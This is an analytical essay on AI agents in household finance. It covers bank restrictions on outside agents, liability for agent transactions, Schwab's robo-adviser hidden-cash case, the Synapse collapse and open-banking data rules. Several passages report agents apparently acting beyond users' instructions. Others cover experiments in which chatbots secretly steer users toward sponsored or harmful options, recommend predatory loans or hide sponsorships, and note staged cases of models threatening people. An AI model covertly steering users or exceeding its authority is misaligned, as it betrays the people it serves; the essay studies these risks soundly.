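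On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab described similar restrictions on 16 October. On 22 October the news site Axios reported that large banks had found agents operating inside customers' accounts, some of them apparently acting beyond their users' instructions.

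Several banks have confirmed on the record that they restrict agents, and customers have clearly been sharing their passwords, but the more alarming claims came from Axios's unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Reuters separately confirmed the blocking through two unnamed people, but not the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions.

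In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios's reporter gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She said the agents were largely following their users' instructions and were not draining accounts. Morgan Stanley, which Axios named among the banks responding to the problem, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

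A bank also has difficulty judging whether an agent has disobeyed, because it usually cannot see the customer's instructions. A customer who writes "sort out this overdraft fee" might be surprised when the agent phones the bank, but the request arguably covers the call. A banking source told Reuters that activity is not automatically unauthorised when the account holder shared the login voluntarily.

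The numbers also seem small so far. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, very few for a company of its size. That count includes only the attempts Schwab detected, so it excludes any agent that passed for its owner.

By December the banks had taken different positions on outside agents. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* compares several of these positions, and an article in National Law Review quotes Bank of America's warning to customers.

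| Bank | Outside agents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars them from using a customer's login, but allows read-only links through approved services | From January 2027, treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| Citi | Bars them from logging in or making transactions, but allows limited read-only links | Holds customers responsible for what their agents do |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them, but may restrict or block any of them | Since 24 November 2026, treats an agent's transactions as the customer's own |
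| Bank of America | Restricts them and warns customers not to share their login | Holds customers responsible for activity that results from sharing a login |
| PNC | Bars them from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits it | Refuses responsibility for what customers' agents do |

The banks have good security reasons for these rules, but they also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household money out of checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, according to National Law Review. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year, much of which would go to customers as extra interest.

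Several banks are also building their own AI tools. Citi's new terms do not cover its own agents, according to *Bankerna*, an article in the Swedish financial publication Realtid. A customer who wants an agent that can pay bills may have to use the bank's own, which is unlikely to recommend moving savings elsewhere. A rule that protects customers from unreliable agents can therefore make them more dependent on their bank.

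### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Wells Fargo's terms are among the strictest. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. A firmer clause in the agreement itself, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), says that an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" and that the bank does not have to verify them.

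Much of this extends an older rule to software. The May agreement already made customers responsible for a human helper's transactions, including ones the customers "did not want or intend", unless the law said otherwise. But the bank could check which helper had made a payment. When an agent uses the customer's login, the customer has the same responsibility without a record of who made the payment.

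Wells Fargo also expects customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. According to Realtid, customers remain responsible until the bank receives notice. A bank spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on.

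It is unclear whether US law lets banks pass every such loss on to customers. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* describes a refund as highly unlikely, because laws such as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would treat the payment as voluntary. EURweb calls the question unsettled and notes that a warning in a contract does not by itself make customers liable for every loss. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is still working out who should be liable for AI-authorised payments, and that its chief executive wants a human to approve any money leaving an account.

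These rules also affect how frightening a threat to empty someone's account would be. Customers would have little to fear if their bank promptly refunded every disputed payment, but they have more reason to give in if they expect months of argument over who authorised it.

### From operator to observer

The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates retail finance in the UK, asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change the sector by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. The table applies them to someone looking for a better savings account and adds the closest US product.

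| Role of the human | What happens | Closest product in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person asks the AI to explain an account's terms | ChatGPT's finance feature |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI compare accounts together | ChatGPT's finance feature |
| Consultant | The AI draws up a plan for switching and asks for the person's preferences | ChatGPT's finance feature, when a user asks it for a plan |
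| Approver | The AI prepares the transfer and the person authorises it | ChatGPT Wallet, for purchases |
| Observer | The AI moves money within agreed limits and the person checks the results | Robinhood's agentic accounts, for trading |

Mills does not expect every service to reach the last stage and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit either UK rules or public opinion. The risks change with each stage. An operator's main risk is an inaccurate answer, while a consultant may rely too much on the AI's recommendations. An approver's risk depends largely on the permissions and safeguards set up beforehand. An observer no longer makes each decision, so it is harder to establish what they consented to and who should compensate them for a mistake.

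The scale measures how much the person still decides, not how much harm the system could do. Someone who gives an agent their bank password and asks it only to summarise their spending is an operator, yet the agent could empty the account. A Robinhood customer who lets an agent trade all day is an observer, but can lose only the money they set aside for it. Judging whether someone could be coerced requires knowing what the system can do as well as what it usually does.

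The review's consumer research found that one in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest where choices felt complex or high-stakes, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few people seemed to realise that the formal routes to redress would not apply to that advice.

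These figures measure attitudes, and people may behave differently when an agent requests access to their savings. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Wired that most people do not know what agents are. But the interest in debt advice matters because people in debt can least afford a mistake and may have nobody else to ask. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, so many would have no adviser without an AI one.

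An assistant can also make people less dependent on their banks. Mills reports that UK savers keep £300 billion in accounts paying little interest and that few people switch providers. An assistant that found a better account and handled the paperwork would make leaving a bank much easier. Some of the bank's power might then pass to the company that owns the assistant, which could influence which accounts the customer sees and in what order.

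### Which kinds of access could support coercion

Someone who controls an assistant could threaten to withdraw a service the user needs, or to use the assistant's access to cause harm. A threat to withdraw ChatGPT's finance feature would be weak, because the user would lose a useful view of their money but their bank account and bill payments would work as before.

The user's financial information is a more plausible means of pressure, since someone could threaten to expose a user's gambling, for example, without being able to move money. Such a threat is more likely to come from a thief or a partner who gets into the user's ChatGPT account than from OpenAI. Disconnecting the bank would not remove the danger at once, because OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete the data, and it would not help if someone had already copied the data.

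ChatGPT Wallet would be hard to use to coerce people while they approve each purchase, because they can decline and use the same card in a shop. That could change if people approve a year's spending in advance and stop tracking their regular purchases. At Robinhood, an agent could threaten only the money in the separate account, and the customer can shut the agent off. Robinhood itself could freeze the account, but customers of any broker face that risk.

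Password access is the most dangerous of these arrangements. Whoever controls the agent could threaten to send the mortgage money elsewhere or lock the household out of the account by changing the login. A household that acts quickly can change its password, call the bank and pay the mortgage itself. The threat works much better against people who no longer know their password, have also let the agent run their email, or don't know which bills are due.

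Banks also have considerable power over their customers. Under the May agreement, Wells Fargo could end a customer's online access at any time unless the law required otherwise, and it promised only to try to give notice. Ending access did not entitle the bank to keep the customer's money, and the customer could still use a branch or the telephone. A household would have fewer alternatives in a dispute with an AI company that held both its money and its payment instructions.

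These products and reports include no documented case of an agent, or the company behind it, using account access to make a customer accept terms. The agents that reportedly phoned call centres may have exceeded their instructions, but nobody has said they demanded anything from their users. Researchers have seen AI models threaten people, but in staged experiments.

This is weak evidence that it has never happened. The products are only months old, and few people use them. Victims may also not call what happened coercion, just as the complainants in *Shortchanged* hardly ever called their experience financial abuse. If a partner or a thief forced someone to hand over money through an agent that used the victim's own login, the bank's records would probably show only a customer making transfers.

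## Schwab's automated adviser and hidden steering

A company that controls someone's savings can profit at their expense without demanding anything from them. The brokerage Charles Schwab did this, according to its regulator, through Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser it introduced in 2015. The software chooses a mix of funds and cash to suit a client's goals and attitude to risk, then trades automatically to maintain that mix. It is much simpler than a modern AI agent, but it has full write access because it moves clients' money without asking them each time.

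### How the cash paid Schwab

Schwab charged no advisory fee for the service. It kept part of each portfolio in cash at its own bank, which lent the money out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients and kept the difference. Shidler (2015), in *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee*, reported that cash would make up 7% to 30% of a portfolio.

In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, settled with three Schwab subsidiaries over this arrangement. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) sets out its findings for March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service sought optimal returns. It did not tell them that its own analyses showed the cash would,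 under most market conditions, leave them with less money for the same risk. It also advertised the service as having no hidden fees. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million (about $52 million in gains and interest and a $135 million penalty) and to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and advertising. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* quotes the company as saying that it had designed the portfolios to give competitive returns and help clients through volatile markets, and that it had dealt with the disclosures years earlier. Financial Advisor reported the following year that Schwab was sending eligible clients cheques totalling $52 million.

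### What a free service cost

Suppose a client had $50,000 in the service and the software kept 10% of it, or $5,000, in cash. InvestmentNews' *How much does Schwab's cash sweep really cost clients?* reports that Schwab's bank earned about 0.97% a year on such cash after paying clients interest, or about $49 a year from this client. A rival with an open fee of 0.25% would have charged $125 a year, so Schwab looks cheaper.

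But the client's cost was whatever the $5,000 would have earned elsewhere, minus the interest it did earn. The table compares that cost with the rival's fee.

| Other investments' return compared with the cash | Effect of holding $5,000 in cash | Compared with a $125 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point higher | Client loses $50 | $75 cheaper |
| 2.5 points higher | Client loses $125 | The same |
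| 5 points higher | Client loses $250 | $125 dearer |
| 16 points lower | Client gains $800 | $925 cheaper |

The last row is roughly what happened in 2022. According to InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022* (2023), the main US share index fell 18.2% that year and the bond market fell 13%, so a portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would have lost about 16%. Schwab's portfolio had the second-best one-year result in a comparison of robo-advisers. Holding cash can therefore be reasonable, but that doesn't rebut the SEC's complaint that Schwab chose the amount for its own benefit and described the choice as an investment method.

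Steinberger (2021) reported estimates from the research firm Backend Benchmarking that clients had missed out on as much as $1.13 billion since 2015 by holding the cash instead of bonds and similar investments. The firm estimated Schwab's revenue from the cash over the same period at only about $185 million, so clients lost up to six dollars for every dollar Schwab made. Backend Benchmarking also estimated that if Schwab had invested the cash and charged an open fee of 0.30%, clients would still have been $531 million better off and Schwab would have collected $369 million more. The $369 million figure assumes the same clients would have joined a service with a visible price, which is doubtful because "free" was much of its appeal.

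### Why clients did not notice or leave

The cost to these clients was a return they never received, which appeared on no bill or account statement. A client whose $50,000 had grown to $54,000 had no reason to suspect that it might have been $54,200. Finding out would have meant building a comparison portfolio with the same risk and no cash at Schwab's bank, and people use a robo-adviser largely to avoid that kind of work.

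The cash wouldn't have looked odd either, because sensible investors often hold some. And the software restored the cash level automatically whenever it drifted, so clients had no opportunity to object.

Schwab did not coerce its clients. It did not threaten to make anyone worse off for refusing, and the SEC charged it over what it told clients and did not suggest that it had obstructed their leaving. A client who learned about the cash could have moved to a competitor. In Emerson's terms, Schwab had little power over its clients because they could get what it supplied elsewhere. It could still steer them while they didn't know about the conflict, because they trusted it and it controlled the allocation.

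Self-dealing, which means using a position of trust to benefit oneself without the other person's consent, is a better name for how Schwab managed the portfolios. Manipulation works through hidden influence, so it fits the advertising more closely, since a promise of no hidden fees may well have led people to stop looking for the price. Once they had joined, Schwab had no decision left to influence because its software was making the decisions.

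### Experiments with hidden sponsors

An assistant that can only give advice has to change a person's mind before its owner can profit in this way. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well current chatbots do that. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of more than 5,000. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

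| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

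The accuracy figure measures what share of the books a participant named were actually sponsored. It counts as zero for anyone who noticed nothing, which was most people. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right book.

Instructing the chatbots to persuade made people much more likely to choose a sponsored book, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Chatting without that instruction had little effect. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to the alternatives or described them in a few flat words. Praise for the sponsored books, which appeared in nearly every conversation, was a weaker predictor. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. They still matter for how users protect themselves, because it is harder to be suspicious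 of a dull description of a good product than of a gushing description of a bad one.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. People whom a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. That reading seems generous, because roughly two-thirds of participants in every group took the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Few of them can have cared much which book they had chosen, and steering someone's choice of novel is easier than steering their choice of mortgage. The experiment lasted one session, and the researchers leave open whether repeated use would build trust or suspicion.

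In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial dilemmas, the harmful options included products that were excessive or would make the buyer dependent on them. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant and others to one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. With the manipulative assistants, about 60% of financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option. With the neutral assistant, the figure was 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract, but this discrepancy does not alter the conclusion.

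In the financial dilemmas, 87% of people found the assistant that was working against them helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned a possible ulterior motive. When the researchers also gave the assistant a list of psychological tactics, that rose to 29%, but people did not make more harmful choices. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them.

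Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found something similar on a far larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either talked to the model, which had a secret instruction to favour one fund, or read cards slanted towards the same fund. Those who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to switch to the favoured fund and to stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their final plan. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear or false urgency made no significant difference to either result, although it strengthened the views of people who already leaned the model's way.

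Both studies suggest that a hidden goal is enough to make an assistant harmful. A regulator who searched conversations for threats, guilt or false deadlines could therefore miss an assistant that steers people with ordinary, pleasant advice.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one much riskier than the other, and could then revise the first choice. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over into people's final choices. The advice had no sponsor and came from 2024 models without any conversation, but the result gives a rough idea of how much of an assistant's slant could end up in a person's savings. If an assistant's owner had it recommend ten percentage points more cash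 than it otherwise would, and people responded in the same proportion, they would hold about four points more.

Schwab's clients held all of the extra cash because the software controlled their accounts. People who only receive advice still use some of their own judgement, and in Choi's experiment 19% of participants did not revise at all. Software that controls an account applies the preference of the software's owner in full, so giving it write access instead of read-only access makes a conflict of interest more expensive for the client, even if the software is no more persuasive.

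### Whether models go along with a sponsor

A company that wants hidden steering also needs a model that will do it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights, with instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines that paid commission. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise comparable one. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

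On average, models pushed the expensive flight more often on users who seemed well off (64%) than on those who seemed poor (49%). The models thus adjusted the sales pitch to what they could infer about a customer's wealth. An assistant linked to a bank account could see this directly. Poorer users were also at risk. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user asked about a relevant problem, GPT-5.1 recommended the loan 71% of the time.

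Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than most models, but in a disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

The customers were simulated and the sponsorship deals were invented, so the results show what models would do if a company asked them to favour sponsors, and newer models may behave differently. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work with twelve models and added short requests an ordinary user could type. The best of these cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A comparison table presumably helps because it shows the user the cheaper flight and its price. But users have to think of asking, and most participants in Salvi's experiment noticed nothing suspicious.

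### The advertising that assistants carry now

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The test started in the US on 9 February with adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system and its revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* pitches the service to marketers as a way to reach people who are "actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions".

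OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private. If it keeps that promise, its adverts are much more like the sponsored results on a search page than the persuasive chatbot in Salvi's experiment. TechSpot reported at the time of the announcement that a button below an advert would open a second chatbot window, where the user could ask for more information. That feature comes closer to persuasion, although the user chooses to open the window.

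TechSpot also reported that ChatGPT would show no adverts in conversations about health or politics, but mentioned no such exception for money. For now, the bank-linking preview is open only to subscribers on an expensive plan, while adverts appear only on the two cheapest plans. If the finance feature reached those plans, OpenAI would hold users' overdraft histories and sell advertising space to lenders in the same product. OpenAI's principles would still forbid paid-for answers, but users would have no practical way to check whether the company followed them.

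*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google already uses both the user's query and the generated answer to place adverts in its AI Overviews, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation to make adverts more relevant. The paper also describes an incentive unrelated to sponsors. A company can charge more for an advert-free plan by making its cheaper plans worse, because its best customers then have a poorer alternative. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, which would not help adults with money troubles.

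### Whether disclosure would have helped Schwab's clients

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the company disclose it, and Schwab had disclosed a good deal. Shidler reported in February 2015, based on Schwab's regulatory filing, that the cash would go to Schwab's bank and that the bank's profits would pay for the "free" service. The filing also listed the 0.30% fee that this income replaced. An attentive client could have known where the money went before investing.

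Clients could not have known about Schwab's internal finding that the cash would usually leave them with less money. If Schwab had published the finding as a sum, such as "in most years this cash is likely to cost you more than $125", people could have compared it with a competitor's fee. Journalists and comparison sites could have done the same for people who never read the documents. This disclosure would probably have helped a fair number of clients.

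It would have done less for the rest. In Salvi's experiment, warnings and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's arguments. In Choi's experiment, a short explanation of the recommended portfolio had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the recommendation. Neither result comes from a robo-adviser, but both count against the idea that people adjust their decisions after reading a relevant sentence.

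In late 2025, Charles Schwab was still placing part of each portfolio at its own bank. It told visitors to its website that some cash alternatives outside the program "pay a higher yield". This disclosure is true and easy to find, but it omits how much higher the yield is. The service still has no management fee, according to NerdWallet's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review 2026*.

Schwab would have protected clients better by offering them a choice than by giving them a statement. It could have asked each new client whether to hold the cash and pay no fee, or invest it and pay 0.30%. Some would have chosen the cash and been glad of it in 2022. All of them would have seen the price when they decided, and Schwab would have had no reason to describe it as anything but a price.

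Clients who sued to recover their losses had less success than the SEC. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* reports that in the week before Schwab's settlement with the SEC, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action, which claimed as much as $500 million, on jurisdictional grounds. Clients therefore depended on a regulator with the authority to act for them.

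### A duty of loyalty for AI assistants

The SEC has that authority over Schwab partly because investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The makers of general-purpose chatbots owe their users no such duty, but Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that they should, because people confide in chatbots and take advice from them much as they do with lawyers and doctors.

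Such a duty would allow honest mistakes but forbid self-dealing. An assistant whose maker took money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked about loans, or decline to advise if the conflict were serious enough. The maker could not sell or use private information in ways that harm the user, or keep people talking when that harms their wellbeing. The duty would forbid answers that quietly favour an advertiser and recommendations like GPT-5.1's of a predatory loan in Wu's test, but would probably still allow clearly separate adverts.

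One objection is that an assistant is a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't advise its owner on every part of life or adapt to the owner's psychology, and that the duty of loyalty can in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. The Schwab case supports the second point, because three companies paid without anyone asking whether the portfolio software was loyal.

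The Schwab case gives less support to Erickson's first claim, that the duty arises from humanlike design, which leads users to treat a system as an understanding adviser. Schwab's software cost its clients money without seeming humanlike. They were exposed because it controlled their savings and had a conflict of interest they couldn't see. A duty that depended on a friendly manner would not cover an agent that pays bills without talking to the user, and a company could avoid the duty by making its assistant less personable.

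The duty might not work in practice. Schwab's subsidiaries were investment advisers throughout the years the SEC examined, so the existing duty evidently did not prevent the hidden cost. It did give the SEC something to enforce, although the settlement came three and a half years after the period it covered. Erickson responds to the charge that the idea is unworkable by pointing out that law firms and medical practices manage under similar rules. But professional bodies and insurers also watch those firms and practices, and AI companies mostly lack such oversight.

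The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. An assistant that must act in a user's best interests might refuse to help with things the user wants, such as buying a vape or betting on a football match. Erickson replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn a gambler about signs of addiction and still provide the information. Erickson would have refusal depend on how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and whether it would fall on other people. These criteria are reasonable, but they leave the company much discretion, and it could cite "your best interests" to block a transfer to a competitor.

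Much of this difficulty comes from demanding both that an assistant judge what is good for its user and that the company behind it not profit secretly from its advice. Only the first demand requires a view about how the user should live, and Schwab's clients needed the second. Under that narrower rule, an assistant could warn a user against putting all their savings into one volatile share and then place the order as instructed, but its maker could not take an undisclosed payment from the company that issued the share.

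## Money, data and memory that cannot easily be moved

Schwab's clients could have left if they had known what the cash was costing them. In May 2024, customers of the savings app Yotta and several similar apps knew at once that something was wrong, because their debit cards stopped working, but they could not take their money elsewhere. This happened because Synapse Financial Technologies, a company that kept records for the apps and the banks behind them, had failed.

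### How Synapse's customers lost access to their money

Yotta, the investing app Juno and Copper, an app for teenagers, dealt with customers but were not banks. Banks held the money, and Synapse's software passed instructions between the apps and the banks. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which later sued Synapse, describes the arrangement in its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025).

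In 2023 Synapse began moving many customers' money from its original partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, to other banks. It marketed the move as a way to get customers more deposit insurance. The new banks held the money in pooled accounts under the name of a Synapse subsidiary, and Synapse was responsible for tracking each customer's share. Evolve still handled these customers' card payments and wage deposits, while another bank, Lineage, sent their transfers.

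Suppose three customers put $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 into such a pool. The bank sees $10,000. If it later finds only $8,000, the balance does not show whose $2,000 is missing, and the bank cannot safely pay anyone in full until it finds out.

By September 2023 Synapse and Evolve both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars too little, and each blamed the other. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 with a buyer ready, but the buyer wanted the gap at Evolve closed first, and Synapse and Evolve could not agree on how to close it. On 11 May Evolve lost access to the Synapse dashboard that showed customers' balances. Evolve froze the customers' accounts, and so did Lineage. When the banks compared records, they found that their combined holdings were $60 million to $90 million less than Synapse's records showed.

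*Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026), from the state's financial regulator, says that tens of thousands of people lost access to their accounts, while CeFPro Connect puts the figure at over 100,000 customers and $265 million. The banks began paying money out within weeks, but some customers waited more than eight months, and many did not get everything back. According to the CFPB's complaint, people reported that they could not pay for food, rent or hospital bills. NBC Connecticut reported that one customer told a court Evolve would return $500 of her $280,000.

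Where the missing money went is still in dispute. Evolve Bank & Trust's *An Open Letter to Synapse End Users* says that in October 2023 Synapse had Evolve send about $182 million belonging to Yotta's customers to another bank. Evolve wrote the letter in its own defense, and Synapse's founder has alleged that Evolve still has some of the funds. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation.

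Customers have had to wait for public money. In September 2025 a court approved a settlement that fined Synapse $1, which lets the CFPB compensate customers from a fund of penalties paid by other companies (CFPB, *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*). In November 2025 the CFPB set aside $46.2 million, enough to cover about half to three-quarters of the estimated shortfall. Fintech Business Weekly notes that the CFPB has not made clear how it arrived at the sum. In May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB had not begun taking claims. In August, Synapse was not on the CFPB's list of cases with compensation, *Payments to harmed consumers by case*.

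### Captivity without a captor

A failure left Synapse's customers unable to get money they needed, but nobody used this to make them agree to anything. The CFPB accused Synapse of keeping bad records, not of making demands, and a bankrupt company had little to gain from keeping its customers.

Other people can still exploit such a failure. Suppose a customer has $10,000 frozen and rent due on Friday. If the bank that owes the money offers $6,000 today on the condition that the customer gives up the rest, it is coercing the customer under Wertheimer's test, because the customer is entitled to the full amount and cannot reasonably wait for it. If an unconnected investor offers $6,000 for the right to collect the $10,000 later, that is a hard bargain but not a threat, even though the customer is just as desperate.

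A healthy company has good reason to keep accurate records, since it loses business when they fail, but much less reason to make leaving easy, because its profits may depend on customers staying. Better bookkeeping would have protected Synapse's customers, but it would not help someone whose provider keeps accurate records and refuses to hand them over.

An AI company could recreate Synapse's arrangement by pooling users' money and keeping the only list of who owns what. OpenAI's finance feature and Wallet instead leave users' money in their bank or on their card. The CFPB argued that Synapse's customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they had no way of knowing that the balance in the app differed from the bank's. A household can check the bank's figure itself if its agent works through an account in the household's own name.

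### Who may fetch a customer's bank data

A household whose money is safe still needs its records to compare accounts or set up a new agent. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires financial institutions to give customers certain account data on request. The details depend on Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains.

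The CFPB issued such a rule in October 2024. It would have required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with any company the customer authorised. Banks would have used a dedicated connection, so that customers no longer had to give other companies their passwords. Banks sued within hours. They objected, among other things, to having to build these connections without being able to charge data aggregators, companies such as Plaid that profit from linking apps to banks.

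In 2025 the new administration first asked a court to strike down the rule. According to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield*, that opened the way for JPMorgan to start charging aggregators in July. Financial technology and crypto companies complained that the fees could put some of them out of business. The CFPB then asked to pause the case while it rewrote the rule. JPMorgan and Plaid reached a paid agreement.

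JPMorgan found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Answering the other 87% costs the bank money, which was its argument for charging. But those requests could include some that customers want, such as an overnight check for an approaching overdraft, and an AI agent that watches an account would make many requests of that kind.

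The rule has had no practical effect so far. Its first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed while a court order barred the CFPB from enforcing it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). In August the CFPB sent a replacement to the White House for review. Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* says the bureau was considering letting banks charge aggregators limited fees. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on what the rule said about fees. National Law Review reported that the CFPB had not published a final rule by late October.

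For now, each bank largely decides who may fetch its customers' data and at what price. Customers can still download their own statements, so a fee for data access need not stop them from leaving. But a free comparison app that earns a few dollars a year from each user could not survive a fee of that size, and its users would lose a tool that might have shown them a better account. A fee that only covered the cost of the connection would do much less damage than one set to keep competitors out.

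Agents also depend on these links. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse gets its users' balances and transactions through Plaid. A household that wants to replace Muse with a rival therefore needs its bank to accept the rival's link too.

### What a finance agent remembers

A household switching to a new agent would want to take more than its bank data. After two years, the agent that makes the household's 40 payments may have learned that the gas company double-billed in January, that the car insurance renews in March, and that in a tight month the family would rather pay the gym late than the school. The family told it some of this, and it inferred the rest from their behaviour.

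Users can already take some of their data with them. ChatGPT lets them download their past conversations, and Anthropic's Claude lets them export its saved memories as text and import similar text from a rival. European data protection law gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. European regulators interpret this to include data recorded while someone uses a service, but not the conclusions a company draws from it.

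| What the agent holds | Whether the household can take it along |
|---|---|
| Two years of transactions | Yes, because the bank has them too, provided the new agent can get a link |
| Past conversations | Often, but as a long file in which the useful instructions are hard to find |
| Stated preferences, such as "ask me before paying the builder" | Yes, if someone writes them down as text |
| Conclusions about the family's habits | Only if the company includes them in the export |
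| Permission to pay and to log in | No, the household has to grant it again to the new agent |

The restriction in the last row is a sensible security measure, because a thief who got hold of a file with working payment permissions could use it to take the person's money. But it means that even with perfect export, the person would have to set up those permissions again, which might take a day if there were 40 of them.

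The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) that people may struggle to move their data, their preferences or an agent's "memory" when agents work inside closed systems. The CMA calls portability "a structural condition for dynamic markets". It would like to see shared data schemes, secure digital identity and common standards, so that an agent can prove whom it acts for without being tied to one company's products.

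Mills worries more about who controls the screen or conversation through which people deal with their money. Control could go to the maker of a phone's operating system, a general chatbot company, a comparison service or customers who run their own agents. Mills expects each to affect competition differently. The review also warns that banks and smaller firms could themselves become locked in to a few suppliers of AI models.

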